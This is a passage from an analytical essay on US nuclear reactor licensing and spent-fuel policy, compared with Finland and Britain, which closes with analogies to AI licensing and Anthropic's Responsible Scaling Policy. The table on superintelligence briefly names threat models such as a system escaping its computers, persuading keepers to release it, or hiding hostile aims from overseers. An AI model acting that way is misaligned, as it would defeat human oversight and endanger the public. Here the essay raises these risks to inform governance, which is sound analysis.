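In July 1985 the NRC nevertheless licensed the completed plant to run at up to 5% of full power. A 1982 rule allowed low-power testing without an approved off-site plan, because a reactor that has barely run contains much less radioactive material. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let it assume that officials who refused to plan for an accident would still respond to a real one.

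By then the state had other ways to stop the plant, since it controlled the price LILCO could charge for electricity. In 1988 the company agreed to sell Shoreham to the state for one dollar in return for rate increases, and the two sides revised the deal in February 1989. The NRC granted a full-power licence that April. LILCO's shareholders approved the settlement in June, and the plant never ran above 5% of full power.

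Shoreham had cost well over $5 billion, and it ran for the equivalent of about two days at full power. That was enough to make the reactor vessel radioactive. Dismantling took until 1994 and cost roughly $180 million, and the state's power authority paid the owner of a Pennsylvania plant to take the slightly used fuel. Long Island's electricity customers paid much of the cost.

Each early decision was defensible on its own. In 1973 the NRC's predecessor could not have applied a rule that didn't yet exist, and the low-power tests posed little danger. But section 50.35 relies on the company being able to resolve the remaining questions, and LILCO could not secure the county's cooperation through engineering. By 1983 it had built most of a plant whose last gate depended on people who had not promised to cooperate. The low-power licence then added to the cost of giving up without making that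 cooperation any likelier.

Douglas was partly right, since the NRC changed its rules while finished plants stood idle. Massachusetts refused to plan for its towns inside the ten-mile zone around the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, but the NRC licensed the plant in 1990 on the basis of the company's plan, and it still operates. Supporters of nuclear power can reasonably conclude that Suffolk County used the evacuation question to veto a plant it didn't want. The difference between the two cases is that New Hampshire's government supported Seabrook, while New York's opposed Shoreham and controlled LILCO's revenue.

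The NRC granted these licences without requiring a permanent disposal site for spent fuel, another condition that the companies couldn't meet by themselves.

### One licence, with the tests agreed first

In April 1989, the same month it granted Shoreham a full-power licence, the NRC adopted a second licensing route, Part 52, which settles as much as possible before construction. A company can obtain an early site permit, which resolves questions about the location, and can choose a standard design that the NRC has already certified. It then applies for a combined licence, which authorises construction and, on stated conditions, operation. The application must contain essentially the same information as one for an operating licence under Part 50.

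The conditions are a list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with acceptance criteria, known as ITAAC. An entry might require a pressure test of certain pipes and specify the passing result. By law the criteria must be necessary and sufficient for reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant as licensed and will run it that way. Some cover emergency planning, the issue that led to Shoreham's closure. At least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel, the NRC announces the date, and opponents can get a hearing only by showing that the plant doesn't or won't meet the criteria.

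Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first American reactors to complete this route. The operator, Southern Nuclear, applied for an early site permit in August 2006, and the NRC approved the combined licences in February 2012, according to S&P Global (2024).

| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria in the original licence | 875 | 869 |
| Criteria at completion | 398 | 364 |
| Operator reports all criteria met | 29 July 2022 | 20 July 2023 |
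| Commercial operation | 31 July 2023 | 29 April 2024 |

The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document, Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* explains how the agency checked the list. Of the 875 original entries, 819 came from the certified design and 56 were specific to the site. Staff read every notice in which Southern Nuclear claimed to have met a criterion, and rejected those that lacked enough detail. They independently inspected only a sample of the work. If new information undermined a completed entry, Southern Nuclear had to notify the NRC and show that the plant still met the criterion. It did so for three entries. On 3 August 2022, the NRC found that the plant met all the criteria, which allowed Southern Nuclear to load fuel.

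The number of criteria fell by more than half because the NRC approved requests to merge entries and remove duplicates. "Fixed in advance" therefore means that neither side can change the list alone. This protects the company from new demands and the public from weaker tests, but it means that changes during construction take a lot of work. By the time Unit 3 was completed, its licence had reached its 188th amendment. The NRC now says that some of the design changes it had to approve at Vogtle may not have mattered for safety.

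Part 52 did not keep the expansion on time or on budget. The project finished years late at around $35 billion, against an original budget that EIA (2024), the US energy statistics agency, puts at $14 billion. Much of the overrun came from building a new design for the first time and from the bankruptcy of its supplier, Westinghouse, in 2017. Two reactors of the same design in South Carolina also had combined licences, and their owners abandoned them that year after spending about $9 billion. The owners could learn from the gate what the finished plant had to pass, but not whether they could afford to finish it.

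### What an applicant has to show

The legal standard is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, and the regulations translate it into engineering requirements. Appendix A to Part 50 contains 55 general design criteria. For example, a plant must withstand the most severe earthquakes and floods recorded in its area, with an added margin because the records are limited. It must have electricity from both the outside grid and its own generators, and two independent systems for controlling the chain reaction, each based on a different principle.

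The applicant must also analyse a set of design-basis accidents, which the plant has to survive without seriously harming the public. In the best-known example, the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor breaks completely. The applicant must assume that outside power has also failed, along with the single piece of emergency equipment whose loss would make the accident worst. Emergency cooling must still keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and meet other limits.

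This approach doesn't measure how likely an accident is. In 1986 the NRC adopted two quantitative safety goals. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the yearly limit is 5 in 10 million for prompt death. The limit for fatal cancer is about 2 in a million.

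Estimating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and the spread of radioactive material, so the NRC commonly uses a simpler proxy, a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A second proxy limits the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material to 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. In one NRC staff calculation, such a release gives a person nearby about a 3% chance of prompt death, so the yearly risk at that limit is 0.00001 × 0.03, or 3 in 10 million, which is within the goal.

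The goals guide the NRC's rule-making but are not licence conditions. They also look less strict across a whole industry. If 94 American reactors each had exactly the proxy frequency, the chance of at least one damaged core in 40 years would be about 31% (1 − 0.9999³⁷⁶⁰). Most plants have a calculated frequency below the proxy, and core damage does not always harm the public. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactive material.

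### Where the numbers come from

Engineers estimate core damage frequency with probabilistic risk assessment. They trace each chain of failures that could melt the core and multiply the probabilities along it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power about once in 33 years (0.03 per year), each of its two diesel generators fails to start 2% of the time, and crews fail to restore power before the core overheats 10% of the time. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage from this chain is 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 1.2 in a million per year.

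If 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel, the answer rises to about 4 in a million. Adding more of the same protection therefore helps less than simple multiplication suggests, as with drug trials that all miss the same danger. Analysts repeat this calculation for thousands of chains and add up the results.

Three features of reactors make this possible. The physics is well known, so engineers can calculate how much cooling an emergency requires. They know, for instance, that the fuel still produces about 7% of full-power heat at the moment of shutdown and about 0.5% a day later. The parts are ordinary pumps, valves and generators, which plants test routinely, and decades of records show how often they fail. The possible harm from an accident is also limited, because a reactor contains a known quantity of radioactive material and its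 fuel cannot explode like a nuclear bomb.

Even so, the estimates can miss causes of accidents. Operators at Three Mile Island misread a stuck valve and reduced the emergency cooling, and at Fukushima in 2011 one tsunami disabled the backup power of several reactors. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors, there have been five severe core accidents worldwide in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is two and a half times the American proxy. The count includes older and foreign designs that the NRC never licensed, so it doesn't refute the estimates for American plants, but it is a reason not to take them literally.

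### The overhaul ordered in 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order enforces the deadline by capping the fees the NRC can charge, so an application is not automatically approved if the NRC misses the deadline. The company still bears the burden of proof, but the NRC has less time to find faults.

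The largest completed change to the licensing routes is Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026. It is optional and leaves in place Parts 50 and 52, which were written largely for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Many new designs use other coolants. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants under Part 53 propose their own measures of risk and show how their designs perform against them. Probabilistic risk assessment mostly supplements the older rules, but under Part 53 it is central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and how to plan for emergencies. This approach suits unfamiliar designs, although they have the least failure data for estimating risk.

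On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader revision of the older routes. The proposal contains 17 measures in 553 pages, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. It would let applicants justify departures from the general design criteria without requesting a formal exemption, and would limit design-basis accidents to "credible, realistic risks". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of the year. Until then, the existing requirements apply.

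The procedures around the gate are changing faster. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new rules, with strict deadlines, for contested hearings in cases announced from 3 December 2026. Another rule lets applicants reuse safety evidence from reactors that the energy and defence departments have authorised. In November the NRC moved to narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviews required by law and issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The change is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

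The NRC says it will still review every application independently and that its safety standards have not changed. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, worry that military evidence may be classified and may rest on different tolerances for risk. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced staff. The loss matters more under Part 53 than under the older rules, because judging an applicant's own measure of risk takes more expertise than checking a temperature against a limit.

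### The British safety case

A nuclear operator in Britain needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation and, as a condition of that licence, must have a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Pistillo would have AI companies write. The main claim might be that losing outside power will not release radioactive material. Narrower claims support it, such as that the backup generators will start and that one is enough. Test records, calculations and inspections support each of those. The operator writes the case and updates it as the plant changes, and the regulator looks for weak points.

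The operator must also show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, so meeting a fixed limit is not enough. The phrase goes back to a 1949 court judgment on a coal miner's death, which requires an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The regulator's upper level for the yearly risk of death from accidents to someone off the site is 1 in 10,000, and its objective is 1 in a million. An operator between the two must explain why it hasn't done more. The NRC has long used a similar principle for radiation doses, but in July 2026 it proposed dropping the principle because officials think it has led to excessive caution at very low doses.

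The people who write a safety case usually believe that the system is safe and may collect evidence for that conclusion, a weakness that a list of tests avoids. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that probably destroyed it.

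A safety case is an affirmative demonstration, because missing or unclear evidence counts against the operator. It also has some features of a plan, since it covers the plant from design to decommissioning and sets out who must do what. But each safety case concerns a single site, so a government could approve a sound one for every plant and still have no policy on how many reactors to build, who should pay for them, or where the waste should go.

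### Reactor licensing as a model for AI

Researchers have proposed licences and safety cases for AI. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues suggest requiring a government licence to deploy the most capable models widely, and possibly another to develop them, citing power generation among the precedents. They would require licences only where there is evidence that an activity could cause large-scale harm and other regulation seems inadequate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on the NRC's separate construction and operating licences, and likens isolation from outside networks and protection against theft to a reactor's accident-prevention features. Under its proposal, developers would have to make a safety case for a model's release before they began developing it, which is closer to Part 52 than to the process used for Shoreham.

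*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear precedents. Most concern weapons, treaties and international agencies. The works on domestic safety regulation are newer and fairly optimistic. In one of them, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set beforehand.

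Hatz collects the objections that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that AI changes faster, that private companies dominate it, and that people disagree about its dangers. Regulators would also face opaque systems, unclear safety goals and sensitive commercial information. Several of the works adapt the model in response, for instance by leaving some audits to private firms under public supervision while government bodies test the most dangerous abilities. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it supplies concepts, shows what won't work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show that a licensing system would transfer to AI.

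The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor has argued that nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for AI because they involve central control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies that its model is civilian nuclear power, which it calls the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. But reactor regulators also depend on physical constraints. The danger from a given quantity of reactor fuel doesn't change in two years, whereas *Certified Safe* notes that a 2021 AI model with 280 billion parameters performs worse than a late-2023 model with 7 billion. A rule based on size would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

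AI also lacks most of the features that make it possible to calculate risk numbers for reactors. No theory predicts what a trained model will do as reliably as physics predicts the heat in a reactor's fuel. Records of failures in today's models may be a poor guide to failures in the next one, and the harm has no obvious limit if a model can be copied. A supporter of licensing could answer that the US licensed reactors for almost two decades before the first full probabilistic risk assessment appeared in 1975. Early regulators relied on distance from cities, strong containment and analysis of the worst accident they considered credible. Those methods didn't need probabilities, but they did need agreement on a worst accident, which AI researchers don't have.

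Part 52 requires even more agreement, because someone has to write the tests before construction begins. Vogtle's operator could take most of its criteria from a design the NRC had already certified. A regulator that licensed an AI training run today would have to invent most of the criteria, or let the developer start and settle the rest later, as LILCO did.

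## Spent nuclear fuel: reactors licensed before a disposal site existed

The company building Shoreham left the question of evacuation until the plant was almost finished, and the American nuclear industry as a whole put off the question of waste, which is still unresolved. Since the 1950s, regulators have licensed well over a hundred power reactors, checking each one's design, site and operator, while the country had no permanent place to put their spent fuel.

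Fuel lasts four to six years in a reactor. When it comes out, it can give anyone close by a fatal dose of radiation within minutes, according to *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Operators cool the fuel in a deep pool for at least five years and can then move it into dry casks, which are steel containers inside concrete ones. The fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years. Experts agree that it should end up in a geologic repository deep underground, where rock and engineered barriers would isolate it.

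### Licensing on confidence

In the 1970s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that someone could dispose of their waste safely. The NRC refused in 1977 because it read the law as requiring that finding only when someone applied to open a repository. But according to the NRC's *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010), it also promised, as a matter of policy, not to continue licensing reactors without reasonable confidence that the waste "can and will in due course be disposed of safely".

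The promise was a tripwire, to be triggered if the NRC lost confidence in eventual disposal. But that confidence depended on the NRC's own forecast of what Congress, the Department of Energy and some future host state would do, and an unfavourable forecast would have halted the NRC's main work.

Meanwhile, plants were running out of room in their spent fuel pools. Vermont Yankee wanted to raise its pool's capacity from 600 fuel assemblies to 2,000 by packing them closer together. According to the D.C. Circuit's 1979 ruling in *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the two reactors at Prairie Island in Minnesota would have had to shut down by the spring of 1979 without more room. The court let the expansions stand but told the NRC to consider whether there was reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007 to 2009, when the plants' licences would expire,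 and, if not, whether the fuel could safely stay at the plants.

In the proceeding that followed, the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the NRC's confidence needed "a basis in fact", since nobody was yet operating a disposal site. The utilities' group, UNWMG-EEI, saw no technical reason why an off-site facility could not open by 1995. The NRC sided with the utilities in 1984 and issued five findings, known as the Waste Confidence Decision. It later revised two of them.

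| Year | When the NRC expected a repository | How long it considered storage safe after a reactor's licence ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007 to 2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years, counted from the end of any renewed licence |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
| 2014 | No finding in the rule | Analysis of 60 years, 160 years and indefinite storage |

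The 1984 finding used the date the court had asked about. In 1990 the NRC postponed that date by at least 16 years, so the expected wait grew from about 25 years to 35. A 1999 review changed nothing. By 2010 the government was trying to abandon its only candidate site, and the NRC dropped the date and doubled the storage period. Without a date, no missed deadline could prove the forecast wrong, so almost nothing could trigger the 1977 tripwire.

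The NRC also wrote its findings into a rule that applied to every plant, so opponents of a particular reactor could challenge its cooling system or evacuation plan at the hearing, but not the assumption that a repository would exist. Each licence was granted on confidence that someone else would solve the disposal problem.

### Yucca Mountain

Congress tried to write a plan in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which set a schedule for choosing, building and operating repositories. The Department of Energy would build them and the NRC would license them. Reactor owners would pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a Nuclear Waste Fund, and in return the department signed contracts to start taking their fuel by 31 January 1998. The plan had an end state, a route, named actors and money, but no U.S. state was willing to host a repository.

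By 1986 the department had narrowed its search to three western candidates. The next year Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no power reactors. Nevada formally objected in 2002, and Congress overrode the objection, as the Act allowed. The department applied for a construction licence in June 2008, a decade after it was due to start collecting fuel. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reported that the programme's managers by then expected no shipments before 2020. Opponents submitted 318 objections to the application, and the NRC's licensing boards accepted all but 17 for hearing.

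The hearing never took place. In 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application and proposed to end the project's funding from 2011. An NRC board ruled that the department had no authority to withdraw, but Congress stopped providing money. In 2013 a court ordered the NRC to spend its remaining money on the review. Its staff finished their safety report in January 2015 and concluded that the design met the requirements, except that the government hadn't secured some land and water rights. Yucca Mountain therefore neither passed nor failed a safety gate, since nobody had ruled on the 301 objections.

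Very little of the programme remains. The government requested $494.7 million for it in the 2009 budget. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) requests about $12 million to oversee the Nuclear Waste Fund. The fund holds more than $40 billion, but a court made the department stop collecting the fee because it no longer had a disposal programme to spend it on.

### The two-year halt

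Four states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 findings, and in June 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck them down. Federal law requires an agency to study the environmental effects of its major decisions, and the court found three faults in the NRC's study. The NRC had not considered what would happen if no repository ever opened. It had inferred that future leaks from pools would be harmless because past ones had been. It had also estimated the likelihood of a pool fire without examining how much damage one would do.

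The first fault was that the NRC had licensed reactors on confidence in a future repository without estimating the harm if none was built. An agency may ignore a danger whose probability is close to zero, but otherwise it must weigh the probability against the harm. The NRC had claimed only "reasonable assurance" of a repository, which left a real chance of failure. The judges wrote that it apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

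On 7 August 2012 the NRC stopped issuing final licences that depended on the findings. This was the closest it has come to the halt it promised in 1977. Vogtle's new reactors had received their licences six months earlier, but the halt affected other proposed reactors and existing ones seeking renewal. Staff continued their reviews so that they could issue decisions promptly once the halt ended. The commissioners lifted it in their August 2014 order, *Calvert Cliffs 3 Nuclear Project, LLC*, effective that October.

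The country was no closer to a repository than when the halt began. The court had found the environmental study inadequate, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to produce a better one before the halt could end, and it did. *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) replaced the old findings with an analysis of the three storage periods in the table. In the indefinite case, plant owners would move the fuel into new casks and rebuild the storage site about once a century, forever. The NRC called that case unlikely. It considered 25 to 35 years a reasonable time to develop a repository and cited the Department of Energy's target of 2048, but it included neither the estimate nor the target in the rule.

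The analysis rated nearly all environmental effects of storing fuel at reactors as small, even if the fuel stayed there indefinitely. It also assumed that institutions would keep looking after the fuel throughout. Several states and environmental groups sued again, and the D.C. Circuit examined that assumption in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). The NRC had acknowledged that a loss of institutional control would be "catastrophic" but considered the chance "remote". The court accepted this judgement as reasonable and told the challengers to take their disagreement with the policy to Congress. In the 2014 rule, the NRC acknowledged that the repository might never be built, which it had not done in the findings the rule replaced. The rule also meant that the lack of a repository was no longer a reason to stop licensing.

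Private companies have since tried to build shared sites to store spent fuel away from reactors. The NRC gave one in West Texas a 40-year licence, and Texas and a local landowner sued. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that they could not challenge the licence in court because they had not been parties to the NRC's proceeding, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The justices did not decide whether the NRC may license such sites. A lower court had said it may not, and the law firm Pillsbury reads the majority opinion as disagreeing. Texas banned this kind of storage in 2021, so the company still faces opposition from the state.

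### What has piled up

American utilities have produced about 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel and add about 2,000 tons a year. It is stored at 73 sites, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Unlocking U.S. Nuclear Growth Requires a Waste Strategy*. The Department of Energy says a quarter of the sites where utilities store it no longer have a working reactor.

The Department of Energy broke its contracts when it failed to collect any fuel in 1998, and utilities have sued repeatedly for the cost of storing it. By 2009 the government had paid $565 million in compensation. Cawley (2009), testifying to the House Budget Committee, reported an official estimate that the total would pass $12 billion if collection began by 2020. C3 News Magazine's *America's Nuclear Renaissance Deserves a Fuel Policy to Match* puts payments at more than $10.6 billion. The magazine campaigns for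 nuclear power, but its figure is in line with an earlier official one of about $9 billion. In 2024 the department estimated its liability at between $37.6 billion and $44.5 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* (2024). The payments come from the Treasury's general fund for legal judgments, so taxpayers bear a cost that Congress meant reactor owners to cover through their fees.

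These damages could have pushed the government to find a site, but it reduced its future liability instead. When companies were planning new reactors in the 2000s, the department changed the contract for their fuel to delay collection and limit what it would owe for failing to act. It did not publish the new text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026). Owners of new reactors therefore have a weaker claim to having the government take their fuel than owners of old ones.

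### California and Finland

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanent disposal of spent fuel. In 1978 the commission found that no such technology existed. Utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that the state's purpose was economic. A plant with nowhere to send its spent fuel might have to close early, and its customers would pay for the loss.

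California's law is a stage gate that has been closed for half a century. It has kept new reactors from adding to the state's waste, but the state has also gone without the low-carbon electricity they would have produced. The law has not brought a repository closer, because California has no power to build one. It exempted plants already under way, including Diablo Canyon, and in 2022 the legislature voted to keep that plant running past its planned closure in 2025. About a dozen states had similar bans by 2010, and some, including Wisconsin and Kentucky, have since repealed them.

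Like the United States, Finland licensed reactors before it had a disposal site, but in 1983, soon after its fourth reactor started, the government set a timetable. The utilities had to choose a site by 2000, be ready to build by 2010 and start disposal around 2020. A 1987 law gave any proposed host municipality a veto, and a 1994 amendment banned the export of nuclear waste, which had been the easiest alternative to disposal in Finland. The utilities pay into a state-run fund and remain responsible for the work through their joint company, Posiva.

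The project had to pass a gate at each stage. Posiva investigated several sites and in 1999 proposed Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors. The local council voted in favour, and Parliament approved the site in 2001 by 159 votes to 3. The government granted a construction licence in 2015, and Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021. The repository, called Onkalo, lies more than 400 metres down in hard rock. Workers will seal the fuel in copper canisters and surround them with clay. Posiva began a trial run in 2024 with canisters that contained no spent fuel. The safety regulator had hoped to finish its review by the end of 2023 but was still working on it in 2025, so disposal has missed the 2020 target by at least five years.

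Some researchers question how long copper will resist corrosion underground, and the design still has to satisfy the regulator. Finland's task was also easier than America's, because it has only a handful of reactors, all at two sites, and it found a municipality used to nuclear work. But Finland's deadlines let officials measure delay, and the companies that profited from the reactors had to meet them. In the United States, the party that had to find the site was not the one applying for licences, so missing the deadline never stopped a reactor.

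### The ending that licences do cover

Since 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required every reactor owner to show that it will have the money to decommission its plant, which means removing the radioactive parts and cleaning up the site until the NRC can end the licence. Most owners pay into a trust fund that they can't spend on anything else. A formula sets the minimum amount based on the reactor's type and size. Owners report on the fund at least every two years, and they must normally finish decommissioning within 60 years of shutting down.

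The minimum doesn't include the cost of storing spent fuel. Owners must give the NRC a separate plan for managing it, but the plan only has to cover the period until the Department of Energy takes the fuel. The Department still hasn't taken the fuel from Maine Yankee, which closed in 1997 and was dismantled by 2005. About sixty casks remain there behind a fence, and the company still exists mainly to guard them.

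The NRC could require owners to dismantle their plants because an owner can do this alone, with known methods, and engineers can estimate the cost while the plant is still earning money, but no single owner can create a repository. A regulator that asks each applicant only for what that applicant can do will produce well-run plants and leave out anything that requires a national decision.

### The case for waiting

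The American approach has a good safety record. Utilities have used dry casks since 1986, and no cask has leaked radioactive material that harmed the public. Air flowing past the casks carries off the heat, so they need no pumps or power. If a cask deteriorates, workers can repackage the fuel, which the NRC expects to be necessary less than once a century. *NRC approves final rule on used fuel storage* (World Nuclear News) reports that the industry's trade body welcomed the 2014 rule as support for this view.

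More than half of the reactors now running in the United States received their operating licences after the NRC's 1977 promise. If the agency had insisted on a repository first, utilities would probably have burned more coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year.

Waiting has technical advantages too. Spent fuel gives off less heat and radiation as it ages, which makes it easier to bury. A hurried burial might also have been worse than none. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission chose an old salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, for the first repository, but it gave up the site within two years, after geologists found that old oil and gas wells could let water in. Waiting also lets the government change its mind about what to do with the fuel. In January 2026 it asked for ideas for campuses that might include reprocessing, which recovers usable material from spent fuel but leaves waste that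 would still need a repository.

These arguments justify storing the fuel for now. They don't show that the government will ever do anything else with it, and each decade of safe storage has made it easier to postpone a decision on disposal. The option to choose a better site later has little value while nobody is looking for one. The arguments also depend on people continuing to guard the casks, and the NRC assumed after only a few years of analysis that they would do so indefinitely.

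### When the same defence would hold for superintelligence

A developer could likewise argue for building superintelligence now under good safeguards and leaving the lasting arrangements, such as who controls it and for what purposes, until people understand it better. The argument for spent fuel rests on particular facts, and each would need a counterpart for superintelligence.

| What makes waiting safe with spent fuel | What would have to be true of superintelligence |
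|---|---|
| Fuel stays in its cask unless someone moves it | The system can't escape its computers or talk its keepers into releasing it, and nobody can steal a copy |
| It becomes less dangerous with age | The danger doesn't grow while people deliberate, either from this system or from more capable successors |
| Problems develop slowly and affect one site | Failures show up early and stay small enough to repair |
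| Experts agree how to dispose of it and lack only a site | Researchers already know how to keep such a system safe permanently, and only political agreement is missing |
| Workers can still move, repackage or bury it | People can still shut the system down or choose a different end state after years of relying on it |
| Guards and inspectors need only ordinary skills | The people overseeing the system can tell whether it is safe, even though it outperforms them |

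All six would have to hold for as long as the decision takes, which in the American case has been more than forty years. The second is the hardest to meet with safeguards alone, because it depends on what other developers do. A cask in Maine is no less safe if a utility in Ohio builds another reactor, but containing one system offers little protection if a rival releases an uncontained one. The third looks doubtful for any system that can act through the internet faster than people can respond.

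Unlike spent fuel, which can't help anyone find a repository, a superintelligence might help people work out how to control it and what kind of future to aim for. That would give its developer better grounds for confidence in a later solution than the NRC ever had. But people would have to be able to check the system's advice before relying on it, so this argument works only if the last condition in the table is met first.

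Some of the conditions are easier to meet with a less capable system. If a developer kept such a system on isolated computers, gave it no role that others depended on, and had reviewers who could still find its mistakes, waiting might be as defensible as leaving spent fuel in a cask, as long as other developers were waiting too.

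## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, began in September 2023 as a gate that could stop the company's own work. As the NRC had done with spent fuel, Anthropic let work go ahead before settling the hardest question, which was what safeguards its most capable future models would need. It promised to write those requirements before they were needed. Most were still unwritten in February 2026, when Anthropic restructured the policy and withdrew its promise to halt whenever its safeguards fell short.

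### Version 1.0

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which might give some instructions for making a biological weapon but were too unreliable to be much more useful than a search engine. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low-level ability to act autonomously. Each level called for safeguards for storing and deploying the model.

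The tests had a safety margin, measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months to catch gains from later refinements. It would design the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If a model trained with 100 units of effective compute shows no warning sign, the danger should lie beyond 600 units. The next test comes at 400, so the company can't train past the danger between tests if its estimate of the margin is right.

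When announcing the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that the levels implicitly required it to pause training of more powerful models if its safety work fell behind. It could resume once it had put the next level's safeguards in place. The board had to approve any changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of the directors. The one exception Anthropic could imagine was loosening the restrictions, in consultation with governments, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state seemed about to cause a global catastrophe.

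Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined because such models seemed too far off, but it committed to defining ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. This resembles the construction permit for the Shoreham nuclear plant, which let the builder resolve remaining questions during construction.

The gate worked imperfectly in its first year. On its policy page, Anthropic admits that it finished one round of tests three days late, ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The last lapse was the most serious, because the testing schedule depended on that margin.

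### The dispute of October 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended it in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a pause needs conditions for starting and ending, and that a scaling policy supplies both. He also sketched how such policies might lead to a good outcome, in which companies commit to stop at certain capabilities and governments turn those commitments into law. By the time a model could take power from people, researchers have learned to examine its inner workings well enough to rule out hidden hostile aims, and regulators require every developer to pass that examination. A developer that can't pass has to wait until the science improves, so it moves people and money into that research.

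A commenter replied that a responsible scaling plan should contain a convincing story of how to get from the present to the end goal. Hubinger answered that every success story assumes that some unsolved problem will be solved.

Hubinger's answer is correct but incomplete. Nobody can describe a route to safe superintelligence that uses only known methods, so a rule against unsolved steps would exclude every plan. But a plan can safely include an unsolved step only if it also covers what happens when the problem stays unsolved. Hubinger's story covers this because the developer remains blocked. If the developer could continue without the science, it would reach the dangerous model with the problem unsolved, and the commenter's objection would be correct.

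Simeon Campos, who runs the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, criticized the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He argued that in established risk management, a company first states the likelihood and severity of harm it will tolerate, then looks systematically for risks and shows that its safeguards bring them below that limit. Anthropic, he argued, had started from capabilities and never said what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Without a limit, the company itself decides what counts under a phrase such as "substantially increase".

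Engineers can estimate the chance that a reactor core will be damaged, but in 2023 nobody could have calculated a credible probability that a language model would help someone kill thousands of people. A limit can still be useful when estimates are rough. If a company had promised to accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and its experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the experts could disagree on the figure and still know that the company should stop. Campos identified a real gap, which Anthropic has never filled. Later versions of the policy refer to "acceptable levels" of risk and to keeping risk "reliably low" without giving a number.

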